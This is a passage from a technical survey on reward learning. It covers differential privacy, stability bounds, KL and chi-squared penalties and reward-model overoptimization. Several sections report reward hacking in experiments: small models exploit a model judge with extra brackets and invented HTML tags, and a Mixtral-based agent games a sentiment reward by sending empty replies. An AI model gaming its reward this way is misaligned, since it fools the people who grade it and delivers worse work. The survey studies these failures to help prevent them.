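For Qwen and Llama, privacy reduced the improvement over guessing by about 8% at ε = 1 and by about a third at ε = 0.5. Most of these results come from a single training run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs, so the loss at ε = 1 is barely larger than this variation. At ε = 0.5, GPT-4.1 rated the private models' responses above those of ordinary DPO 40% to 49% of the time. The method also worked on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which reached 65.2% at ε = 0.5.

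Jiang and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could recover the training labels by comparing a model's scores for the two responses in each pair. Ordinary DPO raised the attacker's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points more on training pairs than on new ones. With private training at ε = 0.5, the difference was under one point. Ordinary DPO also has a KL penalty, so the penalty alone does not hide labels from someone who can inspect the model's probabilities. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, which covers only a sampled response.

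Protecting the whole comparison, including the prompt and both responses, reduces accuracy more and makes training slower. The standard method caps each comparison's effect on a training step and adds noise to every parameter. When Jiang and colleagues applied it to DPO on the Qwen model, accuracy fell from 64% to 55% even at ε = 16, and training took six times as long.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, lose less accuracy to privacy noise by adding it only when they train the reward model. They keep a language model's features fixed and train a linear reward model on them. This reward model picked the preferred response 58.9% of the time at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2, while two methods that add noise to the policy's training reached only 52% to 53%. The small gain from a larger ε suggests that the fixed features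 limit accuracy more than the noise does. The experiment has no non-private result for comparison, so it doesn't show how much the noise reduced accuracy.

In theory the cost can be small. Cho and Sun prove that the loss compared with the best KL-regularized policy is at most of order

d/(nη) + d/(n²ε²η)

where the second term is the cost of privacy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is smaller than the first once n exceeds 1/ε², which is only 100 comparisons at ε = 0.1. Random flipping at ε = 0.1 makes the data worth about 400 times less, however many comparisons there are. The difference is that Cho and Sun trust the developer to see the true labels and add noise only during training.

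Adding noise to the policy itself can leave it worse than the base policy. In a simulated task with 1,000 comparisons, ε = 1 and a strong KL penalty, private DPO, which adds noise this way, ended up 4.8 times as far below the best policy as the base policy was. Cho and Sun's method closed 57% of the gap between the base policy and the best one.

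## Algorithmic stability in learning from human preferences

The label-privacy theorem limits how far one flipped label can move a policy's probabilities. Algorithmic stability, an older and weaker requirement, limits how much one training example can change a model's loss, which measures how badly the model does on a given example. If that change is small, the model's average loss on its training data is a good estimate of its average loss on new data from the same source. For a reward model, that source is a population of raters, whose judgments may be wrong.

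### From one example to new data

*Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) introduced the version of algorithmic stability that most later work uses. A learning algorithm has uniform stability β if replacing one example in any training set changes the loss at every possible point by at most β. The paper defines stability by removing an example, so its values of β double here, because a replacement is a removal plus an addition. An algorithm that memorizes its data is unstable, because its loss on a training example can jump from zero to the maximum when that example is replaced.

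Stability limits the gap between a model's expected loss on new data and its expected training loss. Suppose the training set contains an example z, and a fresh example z′ comes from the same source. The model's average loss at z is its expected training loss, and its average loss at z′ is its expected loss on new data. If we replace z with z′ and retrain, the new model's average loss at z′ equals the original model's average loss at z, because each is the loss on a training example. The gap is therefore the average difference between the two models' losses at z′. Their training sets differ in only one example, so the gap is at most β.

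This covers the average over many possible training sets. For a single training set of n examples, Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that with probability at least 1 − p,

expected loss ≤ training loss + β + (2nβ + M) · √(ln(1/p)/(2n))

where M is the largest possible loss. The bound is useful if β shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Regularization achieves this. Suppose a linear reward model minimizes its average loss plus λ‖w‖², where w is its vector of weights, and the loss is convex with a slope of at most L. Moving the weights a distance D away from the best ones raises this objective by at least λD². Replacing one example changes the objective's preference between two weight vectors a distance D apart by at most 2LD/n. Each of the two trained models is the best for its own dataset, so 2λD² ≤ 2LD/n, and the weights move by at most L/(λn). The loss then changes by at most

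β ≤ L²/(λn)

For example, with 100,000 comparisons, the standard preference loss, features scaled so that L = 1, and λ = 0.1, β is at most 0.0001 and the 95% bound on the gap is 0.088. This bound is meaningful because a model that scores all responses equally has a loss of 0.69. With λ = 0.01, β is still at most 0.001, but the 95% bound rises to 0.81, which is too large to be useful.

Stability limits the reward model's accuracy. With λ = 0.1, the penalty keeps any two responses' rewards within 2.63 of each other, so the model cannot predict a preference with more than 93% confidence, even if raters are unanimous. Bousquet and Elisseeff note that a stable algorithm has to make a significant number of training errors.

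When the reward model is stable, a KL-regularized policy is stable too, but a maximizer can still switch actions after a tiny change in scores.

### Privacy is a stronger form of stability

The earlier inequality for harm also applies to loss. If losses lie between 0 and 1, changing one example changes a private algorithm's expected loss at any point by at most

e^ε − 1 + δ

so differential privacy implies uniform stability on average over the algorithm's own randomness. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, the limit is 0.105. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014), in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describe this link as folklore among specialists and prove a stronger one. Suppose an algorithm with ε = 0.05 examines about 5,300 records and then picks any function with values between 0 and 1. With probability at least 95%, the function's average on those records is within 0.1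 of its average in the whole population.

An algorithm can be stable without being private. An exact average of many ratings is stable, but it is not private because changing a single rating can produce an average that was impossible before. Further processing can also make the result unstable. For example, a program that chose between two very different policies based on the average's last decimal place could switch policies because of one rating. Such processing does not weaken privacy, which matters when people use the same data repeatedly.

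### The reusable holdout

Analysts usually keep back part of their data, called a holdout set, to test models trained on the rest. The test is fair the first time. If the analyst uses the result to design the next model, that model is not independent of the holdout set, and as this is repeated the scores become too high.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed this with random data. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no model could have a true accuracy above 50%. Their simulated analyst kept attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set.

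Their remedy, Thresholdout, lets the analyst see the holdout set only through an algorithm that answers questions about averages, such as a model's accuracy. For each question:

1. It compares the average on the training set with the average on the holdout set.
2. If the difference is below a threshold, to which it adds random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
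3. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Thresholdout's answers are differentially private, so whatever the analyst builds from them is also private with respect to the holdout set. This privacy limits overfitting, so the analyst can't easily find a model that does well on the holdout set only by chance. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as few of them reveal overfitting. Thresholdout prevented overfitting to the holdout set in the experiment with random data. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 attributes weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

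The guarantee requires far more data than the experiment used. The theorem's formula calls for about 17 million holdout records for 1,000 questions, a budget of ten, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used less noise than the proof requires and say that its constants aren't meant for direct use.

### An optimizer is not quite an analyst

An optimizer that queries a reward model many times is much like an analyst who repeatedly tests hypotheses on the same data. It adjusts its responses after seeing each score and ends up with responses whose scores are too high. Differentially private training limits how far the optimizer can exploit any one rater's mistakes.

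Reusing a holdout set and optimizing against a reward model differ in where the error comes from. A holdout average is unbiased for any question chosen in advance, and the error appears because the analyst chooses later questions based on earlier answers. A reward model's errors exist before the first query, and the optimizer would find them equally well from a complete list of scores, without repeated queries. Adding noise to the answers would slow the search without correcting any score.

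Another difference is that a holdout average draws on thousands of records from the population the analyst cares about, while a reward model's score for an unusual response may rest on no ratings of anything similar. Optimization makes such responses more common. Thresholdout is therefore better suited to testing successive versions of a model on the same held-back comparisons. Even then, it protects only the estimate of how well each version agrees with the raters.

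### Stability when the true rewards are known

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, January 2026) applies uniform stability to KL-regularized training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The training examples in the analysis are prompts, not preference labels, and the true reward of every response is available. The loss is the negative of the usual objective, which is reward minus the KL penalty. Stability then means that replacing one training prompt hardly changes how well the policy does on any prompt.

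The analysis assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The training prompts can leave some directions of the feature space uncovered, but the part of any response's features that lies in those directions must shrink at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the number of prompts. This condition is hard to meet if users later ask about something absent from training.

The table shows how far the trained policy can fall below the best one after T training steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Gradient ascent uses all the prompts at each step, and stochastic gradient ascent uses one chosen at random.

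| Training method | Bound on the shortfall | Steps needed to match the exact optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | n^(−1/2) | – |
| Gradient ascent | T^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2) | n² |
| Stochastic gradient ascent | T^(−1/8) + n^(−1/2) | n⁴ |

With 10,000 prompts, n² is 100 million steps and n⁴ is 10^16, so the last bound has little relevance to practical training. The number of features doesn't appear in these rates, but the hidden constants grow when the responses barely vary in some covered direction.

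Knowing the true rewards makes the problem much easier because the same weights are then optimal for every prompt. An unlucky sample of prompts can leave some directions undetermined, but it can't pull the policy towards a wrong answer. Li and colleagues prove that with full coverage and enough prompts, training recovers the true weights exactly. Their theorems therefore address the risk of having too few prompts, but not errors in the reward.

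The experiments were small simulations without a language model. In the main ones, each prompt had two possible responses, and the number of training prompts ranged from 7 to 22. The shortfall fell with more prompts and more steps, as predicted. But n^(−1/2) changes by a factor of only 1.8 over that range of prompts, so it is hard to distinguish from similar rates in these results.

### Separating sampling error from reward error

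*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026), from the following month, drops the assumption that the true rewards are known. It bounds the difference between the score a developer measures for a policy and the policy's true value. It uses tools other than stability and splits the difference into three parts.

Sampling error arises because the developer tests the policy on n prompts with m responses each. With probability at least 1 − p, it is at most

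(1 + 2ηc) · (√(ln(4/p)/(2n)) + √(ln(4/p)/(2nm)))

where η is the strength of the KL penalty and c is a clipping threshold. Training code estimates KL divergence from the logarithms of sampled density ratios, and developers often clip these to between −c and c so that a few extreme values don't dominate. With 10,000 prompts, four responses to each, η = 0.1, c = 5 and 95% confidence, sampling error is at most 0.044 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of 100 saved versions of the model on the same prompts raises the limit only to 0.066, provided that the developer fixed the 100 versions beforehand.

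Clipping changes the penalty, and the resulting clipping error is at most η times the average amount that clipping removes. More data doesn't reduce this error. A lower threshold reduces sampling error but increases clipping error. The best threshold under the bound clips 4.4% of the ratios in this example, and a smaller fraction as the developer collects more samples.

Reward shift error is the average gap between the learned and true rewards under the trained policy. Tang and colleagues show that it is at most

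√(1 + χ²) · √(mean squared error)

The mean squared error is taken over the reward model's training distribution, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the policy's distribution of prompts and responses from that training distribution. The first factor, the coverage coefficient, measures how much changing the policy can amplify the error.

In the example with 1,000 actions, suppose the reward model's training data came from the base policy and the harmful action has a corrupted score of 1. The mean squared error is then 0.001, and its square root is about 0.032.

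| Policy | Coverage coefficient | Limit on reward shift error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 1 | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| KL-regularized, η = 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.071 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Maximizer | 32 | 1 | 1 |

The limit is exact for the maximizer and 3 to 32 times too high for the others. Testing these policies on more prompts would not reduce any of the errors in the last column. A developer can reduce them only by improving the reward model, collecting ratings of outputs closer to what the new policy produces, or keeping the policy closer to the base policy.

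The limit is also hard to calculate in practice because the mean squared error compares the learned reward with the true reward, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge preference labels don't usually reveal. The main text reports no experiments.

### When all the raters make the same mistake

Suppose every rater prefers longer answers regardless of quality. In 10,000 comparisons between a long and a short answer, they choose the long one 90% of the time and the short one only by accident. A reward model that uses the standard preference formula then scores long answers ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.197, higher than short ones.

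Flipping one label changes this difference by about 0.001. If the base policy gives long and short answers equally often, a KL-regularized policy with η = 0.5 gives long answers 98.8% of the time, and the flipped label changes that figure by 0.003 percentage points. The procedure is very stable, but if the extra length is padding and the short answer is always better, training cuts the share of better answers from 50% to 1.2%.

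The usual checks would not find the problem, because the reward model predicts new comparisons by the same raters as well as any model could. Thresholdout would correctly report that the training and holdout sets agree. With a million comparisons, flipping one label would have 100 times less effect, but the policy would still give long answers 98.8% of the time.

The error in a learned reward is the sum of two differences:

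learned − true = (learned − population) + (population − true)

Here "population" means the reward the same training method would learn from unlimited ratings by the same kind of raters. Stability limits the first difference, which depends on the particular sample and shrinks as the sample grows. The second difference is the raters' shared preference for length, and hiring more of them does not change it. Li and colleagues similarly warn that stable training will pass on any societal biases in its data.

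Staying close to the base policy helps little here, because half of its answers are already long. The developer would need evidence beyond these ratings, such as expert judgments of whether the extra text is useful.

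## KL penalties when reward errors have heavy tails

Stable training does not remove mistakes that raters share, so developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage. How well it works depends largely on how the errors are distributed. It handles numerous moderate errors well but can fail completely against rare, enormous ones.

### The errors a KL penalty guards against

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, describe the penalty as a game against an imaginary adversary who changes the rewards after seeing the policy. Let x(a) be the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward of action a, with a negative x(a) meaning an increase. With a KL penalty of strength η, the adversary can make any changes that satisfy

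Σ π0(a) · exp(x(a)/η) ≤ 1

For all such changes, the policy's expected modified reward is at least its expected learned reward minus η · KL. The adversary does the most damage by setting x(a) = η · ln(π(a)/π0(a)), which subtracts the most reward from the actions whose probability has grown by the largest factor.

The constraint forces the adversary to balance cuts with increases. If only one reward changes, it can't fall at all, so the guarantee doesn't directly cover a reward model that overrates one action and is right about the rest. A short extension does cover it. Let x(a) now be the learned reward minus the true reward. Subtracting a suitable constant from every x(a) satisfies the constraint, and it follows that for any policy

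expected true reward ≥ expected learned reward − η · KL − η · ln(Σ π0(a) · exp(x(a)/η))

The last term is the amount by which reward errors lower the guaranteed true reward. In the 1,000-action example with η = 0.1, this term is 0.31 when the harmful action's corrupted score is 1. The policy's true reward is then guaranteed to be at least 0.46, and is actually 0.89. When the corrupted score is 2, the term rises to 1.31, the guarantee falls to about zero, and the actual true reward is only 0.004.

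A stronger penalty reduces the loss from a corrupted score. At η = 1, a corrupted score of 2 lowers the true reward by only 0.006, but the policy earns a true reward of about 0.58, not much more than the base policy's 0.50.

### How far a rare event can rise

KL divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so a modified policy can make one rare event vastly more likely without using much KL. Suppose an event has probability p under the base policy and P under the new one. Counting only whether the event happens can't increase the KL divergence, so

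KL ≥ P · ln(P/p) + (1 − P) · ln((1 − P)/(1 − p)) ≥ P · ln(1/p) − ln 2

where the second step holds because the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is at most ln 2. Rearranging gives

P ≤ (KL + ln 2)/ln(1/p)

If an event has a base probability of one in a million, a policy with a KL divergence of 5 can raise that probability to at most 0.41, and some policies come very close to this limit. A quantilizer's KL divergence is ln(1/q), so a KL of 5 corresponds to q = 0.0067. That quantilizer can make the event at most 148 times as likely, so its probability is at most 0.00015.

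| Base probability of the event | Highest probability with a KL of 5 | Highest probability under a quantilizer with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| One in a million | 0.41 | 0.00015 |
| One in a billion | 0.27 | 0.00000015 |
| One in a trillion | 0.20 | 0.00000000015 |

A KL-regularized policy will make a rare event likely only if the event's learned reward exceeds that of ordinary actions by roughly η · ln(1/p), where η is the KL coefficient and p is the event's probability under the reference policy. For a one-in-a-million event at η = 0.1, the required gap is about 1.4. Reward errors can't produce a gap that large if all scores lie between 0 and 1, but many reward models have no fixed upper limit.

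### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. Financial returns are a common example. If the errors have a heavy upper tail, the average of exp(x/η) is infinite for every η, so the guarantee above gives no finite bound, no matter how strong the penalty is.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can actually fail, and that the problem is not just a weak bound. If the learned reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, there are policies with arbitrarily high expected learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

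A policy can gain reward with little KL divergence from the original policy by favoring actions that score above t. It raises their combined probability to c/t and keeps their relative probabilities the same, which adds at least about c to the average reward. If their original combined probability was p, the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · ln(1/p). With a heavy tail, ln(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t grows.

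The table shows the exact KL divergence for c = 10 and three distributions of learned reward. The average reward rises by about 20 for the first distribution and 10 for the other two.

| t | New probability of scores above t | KL, tail of 1/t² | KL, exponential tail | KL, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 9.7 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 50,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00015 | 10 | 5,000,000 |

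The true reward hardly changes. The proof behind Aouad and colleagues' scaling law shows that if true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a KL divergence of K can move their average by at most σ · √(2K). At t = 10,000 this limit is about 0.14σ, while the learned reward rises by 20. Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for any true reward with a light tail and call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. According to their forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a true reward that also has a heavy tail could fall without limit.

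The theorem also covers language models that receive one reward for a complete response. It proves that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think a similar outcome is likely when developers hold KL at a fixed target, as some training programs do. A policy can then raise its average score by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it scores higher if it gives up ordinary quality rather than the exploits.

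### Light-tailed errors

If the errors have light tails and are independent of the true reward, the KL penalty works much better. Write the learned reward as V + X, where V is the true reward and X the error. The policy's weighting factor then splits in two:

exp((V + X)/η) = exp(V/η) · exp(X/η)

The second factor does not depend on V, so the policy's expected true reward is the same as it would be with a perfect reward model at the same η. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward has no upper limit, its expected value grows without limit as η approaches zero.

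*Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* finds the same division between heavy-tailed and light-tailed errors for a rule that picks at random among actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. Suppose the true reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability and the error exceeds x with probability 1/x² for x ≥ 1. A quantilizer with q = 0.56 earns an average true reward of 0.80. With q = 0.01 it earns 0.20, and with q = 0.0001 only 0.02, because nearly all of the top scores come from large errors. If the errors are exponentially distributed instead, it earns 0.76 for every q below 0.57. Under heavy-tailed errors, therefore, the density-ratio cap doesn't make a very small q useful, but a moderate q still gains something, as the paper points out.

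The independence of errors from true reward matters as much as light tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores actions with true rewards above 1 or below −1 exactly right, but its scores for those in between have random errors with a variance of 4. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of true reward. Still, the highest scores go mostly to actions with middling true rewards and large positive errors, so the expected true reward levels off.

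### Tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were approximately normal, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify, but a chat model is a much more realistic base policy than one that generates random strings.

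Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so the experiments also included a search for strings that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring string found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. The chat model was so unlikely to write this string that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Choosing the chat model's higher-scoring responses would raise the average far more for the same KL divergence.

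This is fairly good evidence against heavy tails in these two models. But the search covered only a tiny part of the more than 10^2000 possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Rewards from other sources, such as profits, may behave differently.

### Clipping the scores

Clipping the scores, which means replacing every score above some limit C with C, removes any heavy upper tail. With clipped scores, the KL penalty also caps the density ratio between the regularized policy and the base policy at exp((C − m)/η), where m is the base policy's average clipped score. If C is 5η above m, the cap is about 148, the same as for the quantilizer with q = 0.0067.

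The developer has to clip the score of each response rather than the policy's average reward. Kwa and colleagues show that squashing the average into a fixed range doesn't help. Raising the average beyond a certain point then gains almost nothing, so the best policies have a KL close to zero and about the same true reward as the base policy.

Clipping works well when large scores are mostly errors, but it does harm when they are real. Researchers routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1. Suppose a trading strategy gains 1 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the other. It loses about 4 a day on average, but with rewards clipped to the same range it appears to gain 0.998 a day. Clipping only the high scores would keep such losses visible, though the system would then undervalue rare large gains. Clipping also leaves errors below the limit unchanged.

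### The curves fitted in 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes with distance from the base policy. They defined d as the square root of the KL divergence and fitted one curve for best-of-N, which draws N responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-N: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the method and the reward model. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base policy's level at four times the KL of the peak. The reinforcement learning curve does so at about 7.4 times the KL of its peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they extended N to 60,000.

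For reinforcement learning, β decreased as reward models got larger, while α hardly changed. At equal KL, reinforcement learning improved performance less than best-of-N but also caused less harm from overoptimization, so KL is a poor measure for comparing the amount of optimization across methods.

In their experiments, training with a KL penalty produced a higher learned reward at any given KL but no measurable gain in true reward. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments. They warned that the result might depend heavily on training settings.

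*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods like DPO, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent the decline.

Given Kwa and colleagues' measurements, heavy tails probably didn't cause the decline in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward wouldn't cause a decline either. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true reward, so that whatever produces very high scores also makes responses worse. However, they can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

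### Resetting the reference model

Later experiments show that how a policy is trained can matter more than which policy is optimal. With reference resets, the developer periodically replaces the base policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. In theory, each round multiplies an action's probability by another factor of exp(r(a)/η) before normalizing. After i rounds, the optimal policy is the same as after one round with a penalty coefficient of η/i, so resets should do no more than a weaker penalty would.

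Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this by training models to summarize Reddit posts. They used a large reward model in place of human judges. The table shows how often the reward model scored the trained model's summary higher than a reference summary.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed KL penalty | Reference resets |
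|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed penalty, however weak, matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to the path the policy takes during training. After each reset, the learned reward rose quickly and then leveled off. As training continued, the gradient shrank and the policy settled in a region where small changes to its parameters hardly affected the learned reward. The reward model was also more accurate on the policy's responses there, so its rewards were more reliable when the next round began.

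They then dropped the KL penalty and penalized large gradients directly. In one experiment, small Qwen models worked on grade-school math problems. Either a fixed rule or another small language model, which could see the correct answer, graded their work. The table shows the share of test problems solved correctly.

| Penalty | Model judge, 0.5 billion | Model judge, 1.5 billion | Fixed rule, 0.5 billion | Fixed rule, 1.5 billion |
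|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without a penalty, the models learned to exploit the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger one fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented this collapse, so it can do more than Gao and colleagues' experiments suggested. With the fixed rule, which is much harder to exploit, the penalty only limited the smaller model's progress.

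Neither resets nor a gradient penalty guarantees a limit like the density-ratio cap. Resets let the policy drift from the original base policy. At η = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 in learned reward multiplies an action's relative probability by 7.4 after one round and by about 3,000 after four. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that a gradient penalty could favor broad, flat reward errors. Raters' shared preference for long answers might be such an error.

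In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) combine resets with a selective penalty for image generators. They apply the KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images that the reward model ranks highest relative to their average rank under two other reward models. They report that this prevents reward hacking without slowing learning. The comparison can't catch errors that all three models share.

### Labeling the outputs an optimizer would find

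A developer can also correct the reward model before optimizing, but rare errors are hard to find because they seldom appear in the base policy's outputs. In the clinical-notes experiment, labels on eight notes from the base policy didn't stop the trained model from inventing vital signs.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling, which chooses outputs to label according to how likely an optimized policy might be to produce them. They assume that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within a certain distance of the current judge's scores. For each output, they find the highest probability that a KL-regularized policy could give it under any reward within that distance. They then sample outputs for labeling in proportion to these probabilities.

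The reasoning comes from a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best KL-regularized policy for the true reward:

shortfall ≤ (1/(2η)) · C · Var(true reward − corrected reward)

The variance is over the labeling distribution. C is the largest ratio of an output's probability under any policy the method might have to consider to its probability under the labeling distribution. Envelope sampling minimizes C.

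The developer first trains a model against the uncorrected judge and samples from it. A filter then keeps samples at random, with a higher probability for outputs the model rarely produces. The labelers therefore see outputs the judge scores highly, as well as some less likely outputs that would score highly under a slightly different reward.

Dandapanthula and colleagues calculate how much sampling the envelope saves when there is one good output and many bad ones that the judge overrates, and each label corrects only one output. If 100 bad outputs have a combined base probability of 0.1%, about 1,500 envelope samples are enough to find and correct all of them with 95% probability. With 70,000 samples from the base policy, there is still a 95% chance that about a dozen remain uncorrected, and strong optimization would concentrate on those.

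Envelope samples also reduced reward hacking in the clinical-notes and sycophancy experiments, where labels on base-model outputs had not. The weak point is the assumption about distance, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge usually can't be checked. This assumption also limits the size of errors, so it excludes the heavy-tailed errors for which a KL penalty fails.

### A penalty toward an imitator

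The KL penalty also needs a base policy worth staying close to. As with quantilizers, an imitator that gives a probability of 0.001 to an action trusted people never take is a problem. Imitation training reduces the people's KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen and colleagues point out that this divergence can be tiny (0.001 in this case) while a policy identical to the imitator has an infinite KL divergence from the people.

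An optimizer can exploit this gap while its total KL stays bounded. An ideal imitator can't rule out a switch to the reward-seeking program. If describing that switch takes n extra bits, the optimizer can follow the program with a total KL of at most n · ln 2, however long it acts. A KL budget of 20 would therefore allow a switch that takes about 29 extra bits to describe. With more training data, the simplest new event that could trigger the switch becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

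An experiment with Mixtral, an open language model, tested part of the argument. An agent played a teacher talking to a student and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the base policy. The agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 for each 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20, the agent learned to send empty replies. The student then did the same, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. The first few empty replies used up much of the budget, but after that Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing used almost none of it. With a budget of 10, the agent did this less consistently. Another language model preferred the base model's conversations to the agent's 89% of the time when the budget was 20 and 85% of the time when it was 10.

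A KL of 10 corresponds to a density ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student in even one in 22,000 real conversations, so the agent probably moved much further from human behavior than from Mixtral's. In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silence was at least as common, even though the KL per token was lower. The researchers advise developers to watch total KL instead of KL per token.

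The experiment doesn't verify one step of the theory, which is that strategies earning nearly the maximum reward have short descriptions. Cohen and colleagues think silence was probably the best strategy for this reward, but that isn't why it was simple.

The proposed remedy is an imitator that can ask for help. It considers several plausible models of the people it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models assigns. If the models give an action probabilities of 0, 0.01 and 0.02, the imitator gives it 0, and any policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator must avoid it. If one of the models is correct, a policy's KL divergence from the people's behavior is no greater than its KL divergence from the imitator. The imitator's action probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it asks for help with the remaining probability. In theory these requests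 become rare over time, but an agent facing an unfamiliar situation may have to stop and wait for a person.

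## A robot planner with a chi-squared penalty

A chi-squared penalty penalizes making a rare action very likely far more heavily than a KL penalty does. Bakshi and Bose studied the chi-squared penalty in simulated robots that plan by searching for actions that a learned reward model scores highly. Two months earlier, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of systems that score robot behavior, had called research on how far robots can optimize against such scores "largely undeveloped".

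The robots plan with Model Predictive Path Integral control (MPPI), a standard search method. At each step, the planner starts from the 20 actions a cloned policy, which imitates demonstrations, would take next. It makes 256 noisy copies of this plan, called proposals, and the reward model scores the simulated result of each. The planner then weights the proposals by their scores, averages them, and executes the first action of the average.

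Standard MPPI makes each weight proportional to exp(score/λ). This is the KL-regularized policy with the proposals as its base policy and the temperature λ in place of η. At lower temperatures the planner optimizes the score more strongly, and near zero it follows the proposal with the highest score.

### How far the scores can mislead the planner

Let w be a proposal's density ratio, meaning its weight relative to an equal weighting of all the proposals. The ratios average 1, and χ² is the average of (w − 1)². Let e be the proposal's learned return minus its true return, and let ē be the average of e. The planner's gain is its weighted average return minus the plain average. Writing out the learned gain and the true gain and subtracting gives

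learned gain − true gain = average of (w − 1)(e − ē)

Subtracting ē is harmless because w − 1 averages zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares, so

|learned gain − true gain| ≤ σ · √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the errors across the proposals, or the error spread. The two sides are equal when the errors are proportional to w − 1, so that the planner favors each proposal exactly as much as the reward model overrates it. The maximizer in the 1,000-action example is such a case. With a corrupted score of 1, the error spread is 0.0316 and √χ² is 31.6. Their product is 0.999, which is exactly the gap between the maximizer's learned and true gains.

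This limit falls to zero if the planner weights all proposals equally, whereas Tang and colleagues' limit never falls below the reward model's root-mean-square error. It also isn't affected by any error that all the proposals share. It requires only that the error variance be finite, so it covers some heavy-tailed errors against which a KL penalty fails.

The same step works with harm in place of error. If an event has probability p under the base policy, its new probability is at most

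p + √(p(1 − p) · χ²)

A quantilizer with q = 0.0067 has a √χ² of about 12. Any policy with the same chi-squared divergence can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to at most 1.2%, while a policy that matches only the quantilizer's KL divergence can raise it to as much as 41%.

### The best rule for a known error spread

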